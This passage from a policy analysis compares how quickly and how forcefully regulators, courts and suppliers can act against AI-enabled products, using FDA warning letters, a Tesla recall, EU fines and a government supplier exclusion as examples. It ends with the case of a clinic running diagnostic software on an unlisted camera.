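|---|---|---|---|
| FDA warning letter | 2 months after the first meeting (WHOOP), over 9 months after the inspection (iRhythm) | Makers | Publicity and the threat of court action |
| EU fine on a deployer | Not yet available | Organizations that use high-risk AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| Vehicle recall | 28 months of investigation before Tesla's recall | Every car that receives the update | Cost, publicity and further investigation |
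| Account suspension | Potentially minutes | Customers of one supplier | Loss of the service |
| Government exclusion of a supplier | 8 days from Anthropic's refusal to the removal order | The supplier and government contractors | Loss of government business |
| Malpractice suit | Often years, and only after harm | Clinics and doctors | Damages and higher insurance costs |

Investigation takes up most of the time in the slower cases. Once Tesla had agreed to a remedy, it could send new software to its cars without waiting for owners to visit a garage. The FDA has no direct connection to medical devices, so it depends on the maker to change the product or on a court to compel the maker.

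A fall in market value can add to the deterrent effect of official penalties. MassDevice reports that iRhythm's shares fell by more than 6%, to $113.94, on the news of its FDA warning letter. The company had about 30 million shares, so it lost roughly $220 million in market value, though some of the fall may have had other causes. By comparison, FDA's civil penalties for device violations are generally capped at about $2 million per proceeding. Exer Labs and WHOOP had no publicly traded shares when FDA wrote to them, so they did not face the same immediate pressure.

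None of the US remedies works well against the clinic with the unlisted camera. FDA probably cannot act, and a malpractice suit would come only after a patient had lost some sight. The maker is in the best position to intervene, by having the software reject the camera's images or by enforcing its contract, but it would be turning away a paying customer. A regulator that considers the choice of camera essential to safety should therefore authorize the software only if it rejects images from unlisted cameras.
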